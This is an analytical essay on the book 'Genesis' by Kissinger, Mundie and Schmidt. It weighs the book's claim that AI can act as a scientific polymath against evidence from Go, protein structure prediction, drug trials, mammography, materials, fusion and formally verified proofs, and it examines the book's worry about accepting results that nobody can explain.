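# AI as a Scientific Polymath in "Genesis" by Henry Kissinger, Craig Mundie and Eric Schmidt

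## The book and its idea of an AI polymath

*Genesis: Artificial Intelligence, Hope, and the Human Spirit* is a book about artificial intelligence (AI) by the American diplomat Henry Kissinger and two technology executives, Craig Mundie and Eric Schmidt. Little, Brown published it in November 2024. The book covers politics, security and prosperity, but two of its eight chapters, "Discovery" and "Science", are about the search for knowledge. The main idea in these two chapters is that AI can become a polymath (Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt, 2024). A polymath has expert knowledge of several unrelated fields. An AI polymath would work at expert level in a great many fields at once, find links between them, and so speed up scientific discovery.

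Kissinger was national security adviser and secretary of state under Presidents Nixon and Ford. He died on 29 November 2023, aged 100, a year before the book came out. Losey's *Henry Kissinger and His Last Book* relays Schmidt's account that Kissinger led the writing and finished the last chapter in the week before his death. Mundie and Schmidt then saw the book through to publication, and the title page also credits Eleanor Runde. Schmidt had been chief executive and chairman of Google. According to Planet Word's biography, *Craig Mundie*, Mundie spent 22 years at Microsoft, where he rose to chief research and strategy officer, and now advises governments and organisations on subjects including fusion energy and molecular medicine. His work probably made him the co-author closest to the sciences the book is most hopeful about.

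The idea of an AI polymath depends on machine learning, the method behind today's AI. A programmer who writes tax software types in the rules of the tax code. In machine learning, engineers instead start with a network of millions or billions of adjustable numbers and feed it examples. They measure the error in each answer, and the computer shifts the numbers slightly to make the next error smaller. After enough rounds, the network has a skill that no one wrote down and that no one can easily work out from the numbers. The same procedure works on chemistry papers and legal rulings, so a single system can learn many fields without a separate team of experts coding each one.

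### What reviewers made of it

Reviews were mixed, but more were favourable than unfavourable. Kirkus Reviews, in *Genesis* (2024), found "astute if often oddball insights" in the book. Balakrishnan (2024), in *Genesis*, a review for the Indian newspaper Business Standard, wondered at first what another AI book could offer but stopped doubting ten minutes into the book. Coleman (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Hope, and the Human Spirit*, admired its pairing of a statesman's rigour with the technologists' experience. Losey recommended the book but warned that it is not an easy read. The publisher, Hachette Book Group, prints praise from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, but this should count for little because, according to the magazine Worth, Mundie had a part in Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI.

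The critical reviews are more useful for judging the science. In Library Journal's review, also titled *Genesis*, the reviewer objected that the book presents AI as an unstoppable force, soon beyond most people's comprehension, without persuasive or scientific arguments, and that it may never get past hypothesis. The complaint about missing arguments concerned the first part of the book, which includes the "Discovery" chapter. McCluskey, who blogs as Bayesian Investor, called the book "frustratingly abstract and vague" in *Book review*. He thought its descriptions of current AI were the weakest part, with claims that looked several years out of date, partly because of the delay between Kissinger's writing and publication. He still judged the book somewhat important, because Kissinger's name would make political and military leaders take the risks of AI more seriously.

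*Genesis* may be vague, but it makes an argument about polymaths that predates the book and is plausible enough to examine closely.

### Earlier versions of the idea

Kissinger came to the subject more or less by accident. In *How the Enlightenment Ends*, a 2018 essay for The Atlantic, he recalled that he had been about to skip a conference session on AI but stayed because the speaker was describing a program that would soon challenge champions at Go, a board game more complex than chess. Most of the essay is about his fears that AI would produce unintended results, change how people think, and reach conclusions it could not explain. *Genesis* uses the term "dark enlightenment" for where this might lead. Kissinger's essay mentions the benefits to medicine and clean energy in a single sentence. The nearest he came to the idea of a polymath was a remark that researchers were now trying to build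 a "generally intelligent" AI that could carry out tasks in multiple fields.

Kissinger then wrote *The Age of AI* (2021) with Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. According to Nye's (2021) review, the book warns that AI will challenge the primacy human reason has had since the Enlightenment.

The idea of the AI polymath seems to have come from Mundie. At a technology conference in October 2019, he told the audience that people should start to think of themselves as "raising a polymath machine prodigy", according to Mind Matters' *Machines Will Soon Know Better Than Your Doctor*. He contrasted this with people, who become ever narrower specialists because there is too much to learn. He expected machines with the full capacity of humans within ten years. In an interview that Worth ran ahead of a 2023 conference, he said the greatest power of these machines would be "their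 polymathic ability to reason in high-dimensional spaces". A high-dimensional problem, in this sense, has so many interacting variables that no person can hold them all in mind at once. Mundie's favourite example is human biology, which he thinks will always be too complicated for humans but not for machines.

The book's hopeful ideas about science predate ChatGPT and came from a different author than its anxious ones. Niall Ferguson, Kissinger's biographer, divides the credit similarly in his foreword to *Genesis*, attributing the optimism to Mundie and Schmidt and associating the warnings with Kissinger.

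### The argument

Laid out in steps, the case for an AI polymath goes like this:

1. Great advances often come from people who span several fields.
2. The length of a human life and the size of a human brain limit how many fields one person can master.
3. AI has neither limit.
4. So AI will find links between fields that people miss.

Diana reports in *Genius Across The Ages* that *Genesis* credits polymaths with driving progress throughout history. An unsigned summary of the first chapter, survival8's *Discovery (Chapter 1)* (2026), gives Leonardo da Vinci, the medieval scholar Ibn al-Haytham and the twentieth-century mathematician John von Neumann as examples. In Kirkus Reviews' paraphrase of the book, the skull limits the brain's size, whereas AI can grow without limit.

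*Genesis* illustrates its conclusion by comparing human knowledge to a group of islands in a large ocean, according to survival8. Each island is a field, and its peak is the part people understand best. The islands are joined under the water. Someone who spends a lifetime on one island never sees the rock that connects it to the next, but AI could survey the whole sea floor.

It's a good image, but it assumes that there are many connections to find and that finding them is the hard part.

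Jennifer Rexford, a computer scientist and Princeton's provost, said at the book's launch that she loved the discussion of polymaths and the thought of AI as "a polymath in your pocket", according to Princeton University's *Eric Schmidt ’76 shares AI insights in McCosh 50 book launch conversation*. Schmidt replied that AI systems were already testing at 80 or 90 percent of graduate-level knowledge in every field, which no human could match. He said that AI agents, systems that plan and carry out a series of actions towards a goal, would come next and would put that polymath at the service of every citizen in the world.

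### Polymaths and teams

Some great advances came from people who worked across several fields. But the famous names are a biased sample, because nobody remembers the people who studied many subjects and achieved little in any of them. Leonardo could also reach the limits of what anyone knew about anatomy in a few years of hard work, which no one can do now.

The economist Jones (2005), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, built a formal model of why. As knowledge accumulates, each generation of inventors has more to learn before it can add anything. Inventors can respond by studying for longer or by specialising more narrowly. Narrower specialists can do less alone, so they work in teams. The model makes six predictions, including that education lengthens over time and that specialisation and teamwork are greater in fields with deeper knowledge. Jones tested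 the predictions against data on individual inventors and found evidence consistent with all six.

The main problem with the book's first step is that a team can combine fields without a polymath. The discovery of the structure of DNA in 1953 is a strong example of connecting separate fields, because it needed biology, chemistry and X-ray physics. It took no polymath, but James Watson, who had trained as a zoologist, Francis Crick and Maurice Wilkins, who had trained as physicists, and the chemist Rosalind Franklin. The discovery did require combining the fields, but people can do that by working together in a laboratory or exchanging letters, as well as by mastering every field themselves.

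Newer evidence is mixed. In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2026) described work by Hill and colleagues on researchers who change direction. They measured how far each new paper strayed from the researchers' earlier work, and found that the further it strayed, the less impact it later had. Impact fell more steeply with distance in the 1990s than in the 1970s, and more steeply still in the 2010s. Patents showed the same pattern.

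The penalty does not undermine the whole idea that crossing fields is fruitful, because a researcher who moves into a new field is usually a beginner there, while a polymath is by definition an expert in both. It does show how hard it has become to gain a second expertise, which strongly supports the claim in *Genesis* about human limits. Jones himself compares people with AI, arguing that people search near what they already know, whereas developers train AI on practically all the text there is, which gives it a far wider set of ideas to combine.

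*Genesis* makes a strong case about the limits of individuals but a weaker one about where advances come from. The fair comparison for an AI polymath is a good team that can call outside experts, and the AI's advantage over that team is smaller than its advantage over a single specialist. It still has an advantage, because teams are slow and expensive to assemble and a specialist often doesn't know which outside expert to call.

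### Speed and insight

According to Kirkus Reviews, "Genesis" also claims that the average AI supercomputer is already 120 million times faster than the human brain.

The review gives no basis for the figure and does not specify what is being done faster. Dividing the speed of a computer chip, a few billion ticks a second, by the firing rate of a brain cell, perhaps a few dozen times a second, gives a number of about that size. But a brain has tens of billions of cells working at the same time, so comparing single parts is a poor way to compare the whole systems. Even a proper count of total operations would not measure insight, since pocket calculators have multiplied faster than mathematicians for fifty years without proving a theorem.

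Jones describes creative work as combining existing things in new ways, and he points out that there are too many possible combinations for anyone to search. Speed alone does little to solve this problem. A researcher with 1,000 ingredients, such as materials, methods or facts, might have just enough time to try all 499,500 pairs. If the researcher worked 120 million times faster, there would be time to try every set of three, four and five ingredients, but not every set of six, of which there are more than a quadrillion.

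People skip nearly all combinations because they have a sense of which ones are hopeless. In Jones's example, nobody building a rocket considers using spices. If AI finds the links between islands, it will be because training has given it a similar sense across many fields. That is a serious possibility, and a much better argument than the one based on speed.

### AlphaGo's unexpected move

The best-known evidence that a machine can have such a sense comes from Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo won four of five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. Its 37th move in the second game was so unusual that commentators at first thought it was a mistake, but it turned out to be very strong.

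It helps to know where the move came from. AlphaGo had a network that proposed likely moves, which DeepMind had first trained on records of games between strong human players and then improved by having the program play against itself. A second network estimated who was winning. A search procedure used both to look ahead through possible continuations. By the program's own estimate, the chance that a human would play move 37 was about one in ten thousand. The look-ahead rated it highly anyway. (Kissinger's essay describes a program that taught itself from the bare rules. That fits AlphaZero, a later system, better than the version that beat Lee.)

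Move 37 was new, and Kissinger was right to call such moves unprecedented. It is evidence against the claim that a machine can only return what people put into it.

Success at Go may not tell us much about science, because Go has fixed rules and a clear score. Every game ends with a winner, so a program can play itself millions of times and find out at almost no cost whether its ideas worked. A chemist with an odd idea has to make the compound to test it. At the 2019 conference the host, George Gilder, asked Mundie whether the machines he was citing showed creativity or only problem-solving, and Mundie conceded that it was "not creativity per se". Mind Matters, whose parent centre sponsored the event and is openly committed to human exceptionalism, added that games with strict rules are especially easy for computers and that medicine is not like that.

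The objection is sound, but it applies less widely than it did in 2019. Mathematics also has fixed rules and a clear verdict, since a proof checker (a program that verifies every step of a formally written proof) either accepts or rejects a proof. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) note in *Humanity's First Exam* that by late 2026 AI had helped produce formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The useful distinction is between fields where a machine can easily check its own ideas and fields where it can't.

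AlphaGo is the most famous example of machine originality, but it could only play Go, which is a more basic difficulty with using it as evidence for a polymath.

### Breadth with holes in it

Today's language models are far broader than AlphaGo, but graduate-level knowledge in every field, which Schmidt claims for AI, would not guarantee competence at simpler tasks. It is safe to assume that a person who can do graduate physics can also count coffee mugs, but the same assumption about AI is wrong often enough to matter.

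Kelly and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested this in November 2026. They wrote 544 questions that ordinary people find easy, in groups of four close variants, and gave them to 18 models. One question asks how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The best five models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try. But when a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, the same five averaged 85.8 percent. Across all 18 models, the gap between what a model could do at least once and what it could do reliably ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

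Those figures overstate how often AI fails at easy things in general, because each group of questions grew out of one that at least one of five models had already got wrong. The test is more useful for showing where models are weak. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less there than it did with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 visual questions that people answer easily, also found consistent weaknesses. This matters for a scientific polymath because scientists spend a good deal of time looking at things, such as microscope samples and graphs.

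AI may still be brilliant at other things, just as plenty of good scientists are hopeless at something simple. But strength in one field or kind of task is poor evidence of strength in another, and the argument in *Genesis* needs AI to be strong in both of the fields it links. The economics paper *AI in Science* finds similar unevenness in research. AI's returns are higher in biology, where data are plentiful, than in physics, where informative anomalies are rare. Design aids such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, are strong, while tools for coming up with questions are subtler. The paper treats human judgement as indispensable where data are sparse, which is often where a new link between fields would have to be found.

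If AI does find the links, Jones thinks it will be a real improvement on how people search. He pictures research as a long corridor of closed doors, most of them opening on broom closets and a few on palaces. A specialist can try only the doors nearby, while AI can label a great many at once, including doors no specialist would have reached. But opening a door, he says, is often the beginning of a research project. How much faster the whole project goes depends on what share of the remaining tasks AI can do, how well it does them, and how much the slowest task holds up the rest.

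## Claims of faster discovery in medicine, biology, materials and energy

In *Genesis*, Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt expect AI to speed up research in most of the sciences. Ülker's review in *Artificial Intelligence* says the "Science" chapter predicts new drugs, treatments fitted to each patient's genes and metabolism, the removal of carbon from the air, and carbon-free energy. At a Seattle talk about the book co-hosted by ISB, a biomedical research institute, Mundie suggested that AI could compress decades of progress into a much shorter time, according to ISB's *From 'Genesis' to Reality*. Publishers Weekly complained in its 2024 review that the book offers "precious little in the way of evidence", so evidence for these claims has to come from what AI has done in each field.

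### AlphaFold and the shapes of proteins

The best case for the book's optimism comes from biology. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. The chain folds into a shape that helps determine what the protein does. Reading the order of the amino acids is easy, but working out the shape by experiment can take months or years. For half a century, biologists wanted a way to calculate the shape from the order.

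AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind released in 2021, does this in roughly four steps:

1. It searches databases for similar proteins in other species.
2. It looks for pairs of positions in the chain that tend to change together. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often survives only alongside a matching mutation in the other, so linked changes are a clue that the two lie close together.
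3. A neural network turns these clues into estimates of how every pair of positions is related, and refines them many times.
4. Another part of the network converts the estimates into a position in space for each atom, with a score for how confident the prediction is.

DeepMind and its partners have put more than 200 million predicted protein structures in a free database. Experimenters had solved about 200,000 in fifty years. A biologist studying an obscure protein can now look up a good guess at its shape in a minute.

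That guess is a single fixed shape, though. It doesn't directly show what the protein does, how it moves, or how it behaves in a cell packed with other molecules. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Biotechnology and Synthetic Biology* (2026) adds that AI still has trouble with membrane proteins and with some proteins that change shape. This matters for medicine because many drugs act on membrane proteins.

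In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, the economists Hill and Stein (2026) measured how the predictions affected research. Hundreds of thousands of predicted structures appeared almost overnight in July 2021, so they could compare proteins that had no known structure before then with proteins that already had one. Basic research on the first group rose by 15 to 40 percent relative to the second. But they found no sign so far that early-stage drug development had turned to the newly predicted proteins. Laboratories kept solving structures by experiment at almost the same rate as before, apparently using the predictions to help.

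An increase of 15 to 40 percent from a single tool is large, but it is confined to basic research on one group of proteins and falls far short of the compression of decades that Mundie envisions. Effects on drugs may come later, since companies take years to build a programme around a new protein.

### From proteins to a model of the body

Mundie told Worth that the real change would come with "a full model of human biology understood by these machines". Doctors could then, he said, test people early in life, predict which conditions they would develop, and explain how to prevent them.

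Nobody has such a model even for a single cell. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review finds that there are no foundation models (large AI models adaptable to many tasks) for cells comparable to those for proteins. Several groups are trying to build "virtual cells", but the review warns that existing measurement and computing methods may not be good enough. Even the simplest and most closely studied microbes need more than seventy genes whose function is unknown.

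Mundie could reply, with some justification, that human ignorance needn't hold AI back. AlphaFold predicts protein shapes well although no one has written down a full set of rules for folding. But DeepMind could train it on a large set of protein structures that experimenters had spent decades determining. No comparable data exist for cells, and biologists aren't sure what they would need to measure to produce them. A more powerful AI would make better use of the measurements, but someone would still have to take them.

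AI is doing better at designing new molecules. Schmidt told students at Princeton University that predicting the next word and predicting the next part of a protein sequence are very similar tasks for an algorithm. That fairly describes some newer systems, though not AlphaFold. Evo 2, a model that learned from natural DNA much as a chatbot learns from text, can write whole genomes for viruses, and some of them work when researchers build them. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review also reports that 16 percent of the antibodies the Chai-2 system designed from scratch succeeded, against less than 1 percent of candidates in traditional laboratory screening. The review warns that no one can reliably tell what an entirely new sequence will do by looking at it, so laboratories have to test the designs, and they can't test them nearly as fast as AI can produce them.

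### A new drug and a better scan

Schmidt promised a "Cambrian explosion of medical solutions", a reference to the burst of new animal forms about 540 million years ago. The best test of that promise so far is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung-scarring disease that gets worse with age and that current treatments can't reverse.

Insilico Medicine, the company behind the drug, used one AI system to search data from scarred tissue for a protein to block, and the system picked TNIK. A second system generated molecules that might block it. Researchers had long studied TNIK, mainly in connection with cancer, so choosing it for a lung disease is a modest example of the links between fields that Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt hope for. The developers' paper, *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, reports that it took roughly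 18 months to go from choosing the target to having a candidate ready for preclinical work. This usually takes three to five years, according to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*.

Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, reported the first trial of whether the drug helps patients. They gave 71 people one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety. Similar shares of each group had side effects, though some patients stopped treatment because of liver problems or diarrhoea. The amount of air patients could breathe out after a full breath rose by an average of 98.4 ml at the highest dose and fell by an average of 20.3 ml in the placebo group.

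This evidence is promising but weak, because only 18 patients took the highest dose and 17 took the placebo. The trial's 95 percent confidence intervals were 10.9 to 185.9 ml for the drug and −116.1 to 75.6 ml for the placebo. A rough calculation from these intervals gives a difference of 119 ml between the groups, plus or minus about 130 ml, so the difference could be due to chance.

A much larger trial should settle the matter. *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial* (McTiernan, 2026) describes a plan to treat 320 patients at 47 centres in China for 52 weeks. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient had received a dose, so the full results can't come before late 2027 and will probably come later. In *AI Meets IPF*, a post about the smaller trial, members of the research team wrote that no drug discovered with AI had yet made it through clinical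 testing.

The evidence for AI in early detection is far stronger. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, reported on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. In standard screening, two radiologists read each scan. In the AI group, the software assigned each scan to one reader or two and helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas. Screening with AI caught 80.5 percent of cancers, against 73.8 percent without it, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5 percent of women without cancer. Cancers found between screenings were 12 percent less common with AI, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI reduced radiologists' reading work by 44 percent, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive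 breast cancers* (2026).

Only rentosertib is an example of discovery. The Swedish system found tumours that doctors already knew how to recognise, and it added nothing to what is known about cancer. It may well save lives sooner than any AI-designed drug, but it is a specialist like AlphaGo, so its success is weak evidence about whether AI can be a polymath.

### Why faster design saves so little time

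Suppose, for illustration, that a drug takes 12 years to reach patients, with 2 years spent designing the molecule and 10 on everything else, mostly testing. If AI made the design step ten times faster, it would take 0.2 years and the total would fall by 15 percent, to 10.2 years. Even if design took no time at all, the drug would still take 10 years to reach patients.

These numbers are invented, but the problem they illustrate is real. In *AI won't fix a broken system*, Requarth relays a comparison of speeding up science with AI to widening a road when a tollbooth is causing the delay. Rentosertib's developers saved perhaps two or three years at the start, but they must now monitor patients' lungs for a year to learn whether the drug works.

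Optimists reply that AI may shorten the testing too. McTiernan writes that AI predictions of trial outcomes guided rentosertib's clinical development. If AI cut the 10 years of testing in the example by a third, the total would drop to about 6.9 years. AI could also help without speeding up any trial. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, so a system that could predict which ones would fail would save companies a great deal of wasted effort.

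I think this is the best argument for the book's medical optimism.

However, it depends on predicting what a drug will do in the human body, which is where the missing models of cells would be most useful. A trial that tests whether a drug slows a disease over a year also has to last a year, unless regulators accept an earlier sign of its effect.

### Materials

The boldest claim about materials is that AI could devise cheap "synthetic substitutes", a phrase Publishers Weekly quotes from the book, for resources such as oil and gas. As with drugs, a model would estimate the properties of compounds that nobody has made and rank them, and chemists would then try the most promising. In 2023 Google DeepMind published predictions of 2.2 million new crystals and judged about 380,000 of them to be stable. But a crystal that is predicted to be stable may be very hard to make or have no practical use.

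The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has disavowed a widely covered study that for a few months seemed to be excellent evidence that AI speeds up the whole process of discovery. An MIT economics student posted it in November 2024, the month *Genesis* came out. As The Decoder recounts, the study claimed that at an American company with more than 1,000 researchers, teams with an AI tool produced 44 percent more new materials, filed 39 percent more patents and generated 17 percent more product innovations. In *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), MIT said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two well-known economists whom the student had thanked in the paper, said that no one should rely on its findings.

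After MIT's statement, the most impressive numbers on AI's usefulness in materials laboratories can't be treated as evidence, and anyone who formed an opinion from them has reason to be unsure again. The statement doesn't show that AI is useless in those laboratories.

Substitutes for oil and gas also face a limit that better chemistry can't remove. Oil already contains energy when it comes out of the ground, but a fuel made from carbon dioxide and water takes at least as much energy to make as it releases when it burns. AI might find a catalyst that wastes less energy, but cheap synthetic fuel would still need a cheap, clean source of energy.

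### Fusion and Mundie's forecasts

Fusion might one day be that source. It releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the sun does. The fuel is a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost electrons. In the most common kind of reactor, magnets keep the plasma away from the walls. The plasma is unstable, so a controller has to adjust the magnets thousands of times a second. AI can learn to do this by trial and error in a simulator before engineers connect it to the real machine. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists the control of complex plasma shapes among AI's contributions to science.

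Good control of the plasma solves one of fusion's problems. Engineers also need walls that survive years of neutron bombardment, a supply of the rare hydrogen isotope tritium, and a plant that produces more electricity than it uses. No fusion plant supplies electricity to a grid, and ITER, the large international reactor under construction in France, will not do so either. Under a schedule announced in 2024, ITER is due to begin research operations in 2034. Some private companies promise working plants sooner.

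Speaking to Thoman in the podcast *AI Will Transform the World—But Who Decides How?*, Mundie called short-term concerns about energy, water and cost "complete red herrings" because he doesn't expect the problems to last. He sees no technological reason why today's problems with climate, energy and food should persist over the next 30 to 50 years.

The forecast is more modest than it sounds. The world already grows enough food for everyone, and people go hungry mostly because of poverty and war, so hunger could easily continue even after every technological cause is gone. Mundie partly concedes this when he says that people might still choose to fight in a world of plenty. As for the red herrings, a ten-year shortage of electricity is still a problem while it lasts.

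Mundie and Schmidt seem to disagree about how much credit AI should get. Mundie told Thoman that advances such as fusion would arrive in time "independent of the AI". Schmidt told his Princeton University audience that new energy systems need new materials, fission, fusion and transmission, and that all this is "going to be AI-developed". If Mundie is right, abundant energy would help AI but wouldn't be evidence that AI speeds up discovery.

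### More papers on fewer topics

So far, AI seems to have slightly narrowed the range of topics scientists study, whereas an AI polymath ought to widen it. Hao and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025, and trained a language model to identify those that used AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But when the researchers mapped the papers by similarity, batches of AI papers covered 4.63 percent less ground than batches of other papers. There was also 22 percent less engagement among the scientists who followed up on the AI papers. The researchers' explanation is that AI work concentrates where data are most plentiful.

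A drop of 4.63 percent is small. Scientists who use AI may also differ from their colleagues in other ways, although the gap in output remained when the researchers compared people with similar early careers. Most of the papers used older, specialised tools. Early data on language models show the same pattern, but it's too soon to say much about these models.

Hill and Stein found that AlphaFold had the opposite effect, moving research towards less-studied proteins. This is probably because AlphaFold provided information where there had been none, while most AI tools need plenty of data to be useful. If so, whether AI broadens science will depend a good deal on funding for data collection in neglected fields.

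### Gene editing and the climate

*Genesis* expresses more caution about using some of these discoveries than about making them. AI could help scientists decide which genes to edit. According to survival8's *Science (Ch.7)* (2026), an unsigned summary, the chapter raises the questions of where healing ends and enhancement begins, and who decides what counts as an improvement. Patients can consent to edits to their blood cells, and their children don't inherit those edits. The stakes are higher for embryos because the changes can pass to descendants, who can't consent.

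The book discusses carbon removal and solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. According to SoBrief's unsigned summary, the book treats such measures as a possible supplement to human action, never a replacement, and acknowledges that AI uses energy.

The two methods raise different questions about who decides. Carbon removal is slow and expensive, and most of the benefit goes to other countries. Solar geoengineering could be cheap enough for one country to try alone, and it might change rainfall for everyone else. AI may well provide better climate models, which would help predict who would gain and who would lose. The losers would still have no vote, and no international body has clear authority to approve or stop the attempt.

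## Scientific results that people cannot explain

The main fear about science in *Genesis* is that AI might make correct discoveries by methods nobody can follow, and that people might get used to believing them simply because they came from a machine. The book warns, in words that Publishers Weekly quotes, that this could "catalyze a return to a premodern acceptance of unexplained authority".

Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher had made the case more fully in *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution*, a 2023 essay for The Wall Street Journal. It goes roughly like this:

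1. Since the Enlightenment, people have trusted science because others could test and teach each step behind a claim.
2. AI produces correct results, but people can't follow the steps.
3. People will accept the results anyway, because they seem so good.
4. So people may end up obeying an authority whose reasons they can't examine, as they did before modern science.

The essay predicts that AI and human reason together will discover more than human reason alone. But it argues that AI adds to human knowledge without adding to human understanding, whereas the two grew together in Enlightenment science.

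The first step of the argument is true only in a narrower form. Hardly anyone has checked the evidence for the Higgs boson, and most people who believe in it trust physicists. Modern science assures them that somebody can check the evidence, and that rivals with a reason to find mistakes have tried. AI would bring something new if even experts couldn't check its results.

The essay also makes a poor historical comparison when it likens obedience to AI to mass obedience to twentieth-century ideologies. Communism came with thousands of pages of explanation, and the risk of prison was a much bigger obstacle to challenging it than obscure reasoning was.

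### Where the "dark enlightenment" comes from

The phrase "dark enlightenment" probably entered Kissinger's work with *Genesis*. Ferguson's foreword quotes the passage that contains it directly after naming the 2018 essay *How the Enlightenment Ends*, so a reader could easily think it came from there. But Kissinger's essay contains neither that phrase nor "unexplained authority", and the 2023 essay doesn't either. (The writer Nick Land had used "The Dark Enlightenment" as a title in 2012, for anti-democratic political ideas that have nothing to do with this.)

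The worry goes back to Kissinger's 2018 essay. In *What Begins After the End of the Enlightenment?* (2019), the philosopher Hui read the essay as suggesting that a technology rooted in Enlightenment thought was overtaking the philosophy behind it. By 2021 the worry had faded. In *Artificial Intelligence and Galileo's Telescope* (2021), a review of *The Age of AI*, Marc Rotenberg complained that Kissinger and his co-authors now wanted people to accept an AI's decisions without explanation, even a decision that some line of research wasn't worth pursuing. He wrote of an "AI priesthood" and asked whether the age of AI would be a step back to an age of faith. *Genesis* is closer to Rotenberg's view than to that of *The Age of AI*.

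### Whether, why and how

The worry runs together three questions: whether a result is true, why it is true, and how the model reached it.

If a model predicts that a certain compound will kill a certain bacterium, a laboratory can test this, perhaps within days, by putting the two in a dish. Working out how the compound kills the bacterium inside the cell may take years. Finding out how the model arrived at the prediction means tracing a calculation through billions of numbers, and the laboratory might never manage it.

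Kissinger's 2018 essay moves between these questions without marking the change. He asks why results are true when he objects that algorithms "do not explain the underlying reality". He also fears that AI will be unable to give the rationale for its conclusions, which concerns how it reached them. The passage in *Genesis* starts with AI's inhuman methods and ends with a crisis over what people should believe.

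Human scientists are often no better at explaining how they got their ideas. The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan credited a goddess with his formulas. G. H. Hardy, who brought him to Cambridge, pressed him for proofs. Most of the formulas turned out to be right, while some of his claims about prime numbers were wrong, and where he said his ideas came from did not affect how they were judged.

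Rotenberg's own example supports the same conclusion. He contrasts opaque AI with Galileo's telescope, which challenged the authorities of its day. But Galileo had no adequate theory of why his lenses worked. Johannes Kepler published one in 1611, the year after Galileo announced the moons of Jupiter. People could trust the telescope without an explanation because they could check what it showed. They could point it at a distant ship and wait for the ship to arrive, and astronomers with their own telescopes saw the same moons. If only one company can run an AI model, other scientists can't check its results in this second way, by using the model themselves.

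### Drugs that worked before anyone knew why

Medicine has always accepted unexplained results. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and in 1971 the pharmacologist John Vane showed that the drug stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and inflammation. Doctors prescribed it for seventy years without knowing this, and medicine became more scientific during that time. A randomised trial can establish whether a drug works even if nobody knows why.

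Not knowing why a result holds can still cause harm. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind gave oranges and lemons to two of twelve sailors with scurvy, and those two recovered fastest. The Royal Navy adopted lemon juice in the 1790s. Nobody knew about vitamin C, and many doctors thought the acid prevented scurvy, so the navy saw no harm in switching to West Indian limes in the 1860s. Limes are acidic but contain much less of the vitamin. The juice protected sailors poorly, and by the end of the century some doctors doubted that citrus had ever worked.

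A correct prediction that nobody can explain has the same weakness. It may fail when something changes, and nobody can tell beforehand which changes are harmless. This is a better reason to seek understanding than any argument about authority, and it applies fully to AI.

Some predictions are also much harder to test than the effects of aspirin. Suppose Mundie is right that only machines will ever understand human biology, and a model predicts that a healthy woman of 20 will get a disease at 60 unless she takes a drug for forty years. She can't test this on herself. Researchers could follow thousands of people given similar advice, but by the time they had an answer, the developer would have replaced the model many times. Patients and doctors would have to rely on the model's record on predictions that can be tested sooner.

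People might well defer to AI too readily. The 2023 essay raises the question of when doctors will stop feeling comfortable questioning their software, and there is some evidence that the problem has already begun. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested 27 radiologists on 50 scans, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists rated about 82 percent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 46 percent when it was wrong. Less experienced radiologists did far worse when the suggestion was wrong. All of them could have checked the suggestions against the scans, so the third step of the argument, that people will accept the machine's output, seems fairly well supported.

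### Proofs that a computer has checked

AI has made its most impressive discoveries in mathematics, which is also the field where the worry about authority is weakest. A mathematician or an AI can write a proof in a formal language, and a proof checker such as Lean will reject it if a single step fails, no matter who or what wrote it. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, but that usually involves reading far less than the whole proof.

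Machine-made proofs of this sort predate today's AI. In the 1930s the mathematician Herbert Robbins asked whether three short equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the arithmetic of true and false that underlies computer circuits. Several good mathematicians, including Alfred Tarski, tried to answer the question and failed.

In 1996 William McCune's program EQP searched for about eight days and found a proof that the three Robbins equations are enough to define Boolean algebra. EQP had not learned from examples. It combined equations to make new ones, kept the promising ones, and repeated this until it reached the equation it needed. A separate program then checked every step.

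The Quantum Insider (2026), in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, reported that a system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day of a run. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!*, wrote that the proof has a Lean certificate and that human experts have worked through it and understood it. The certificate settled whether the conjecture is true, and the experts could learn from the proof why it is true. How the model came up with the proof remains obscure, but this has done mathematics very little harm.

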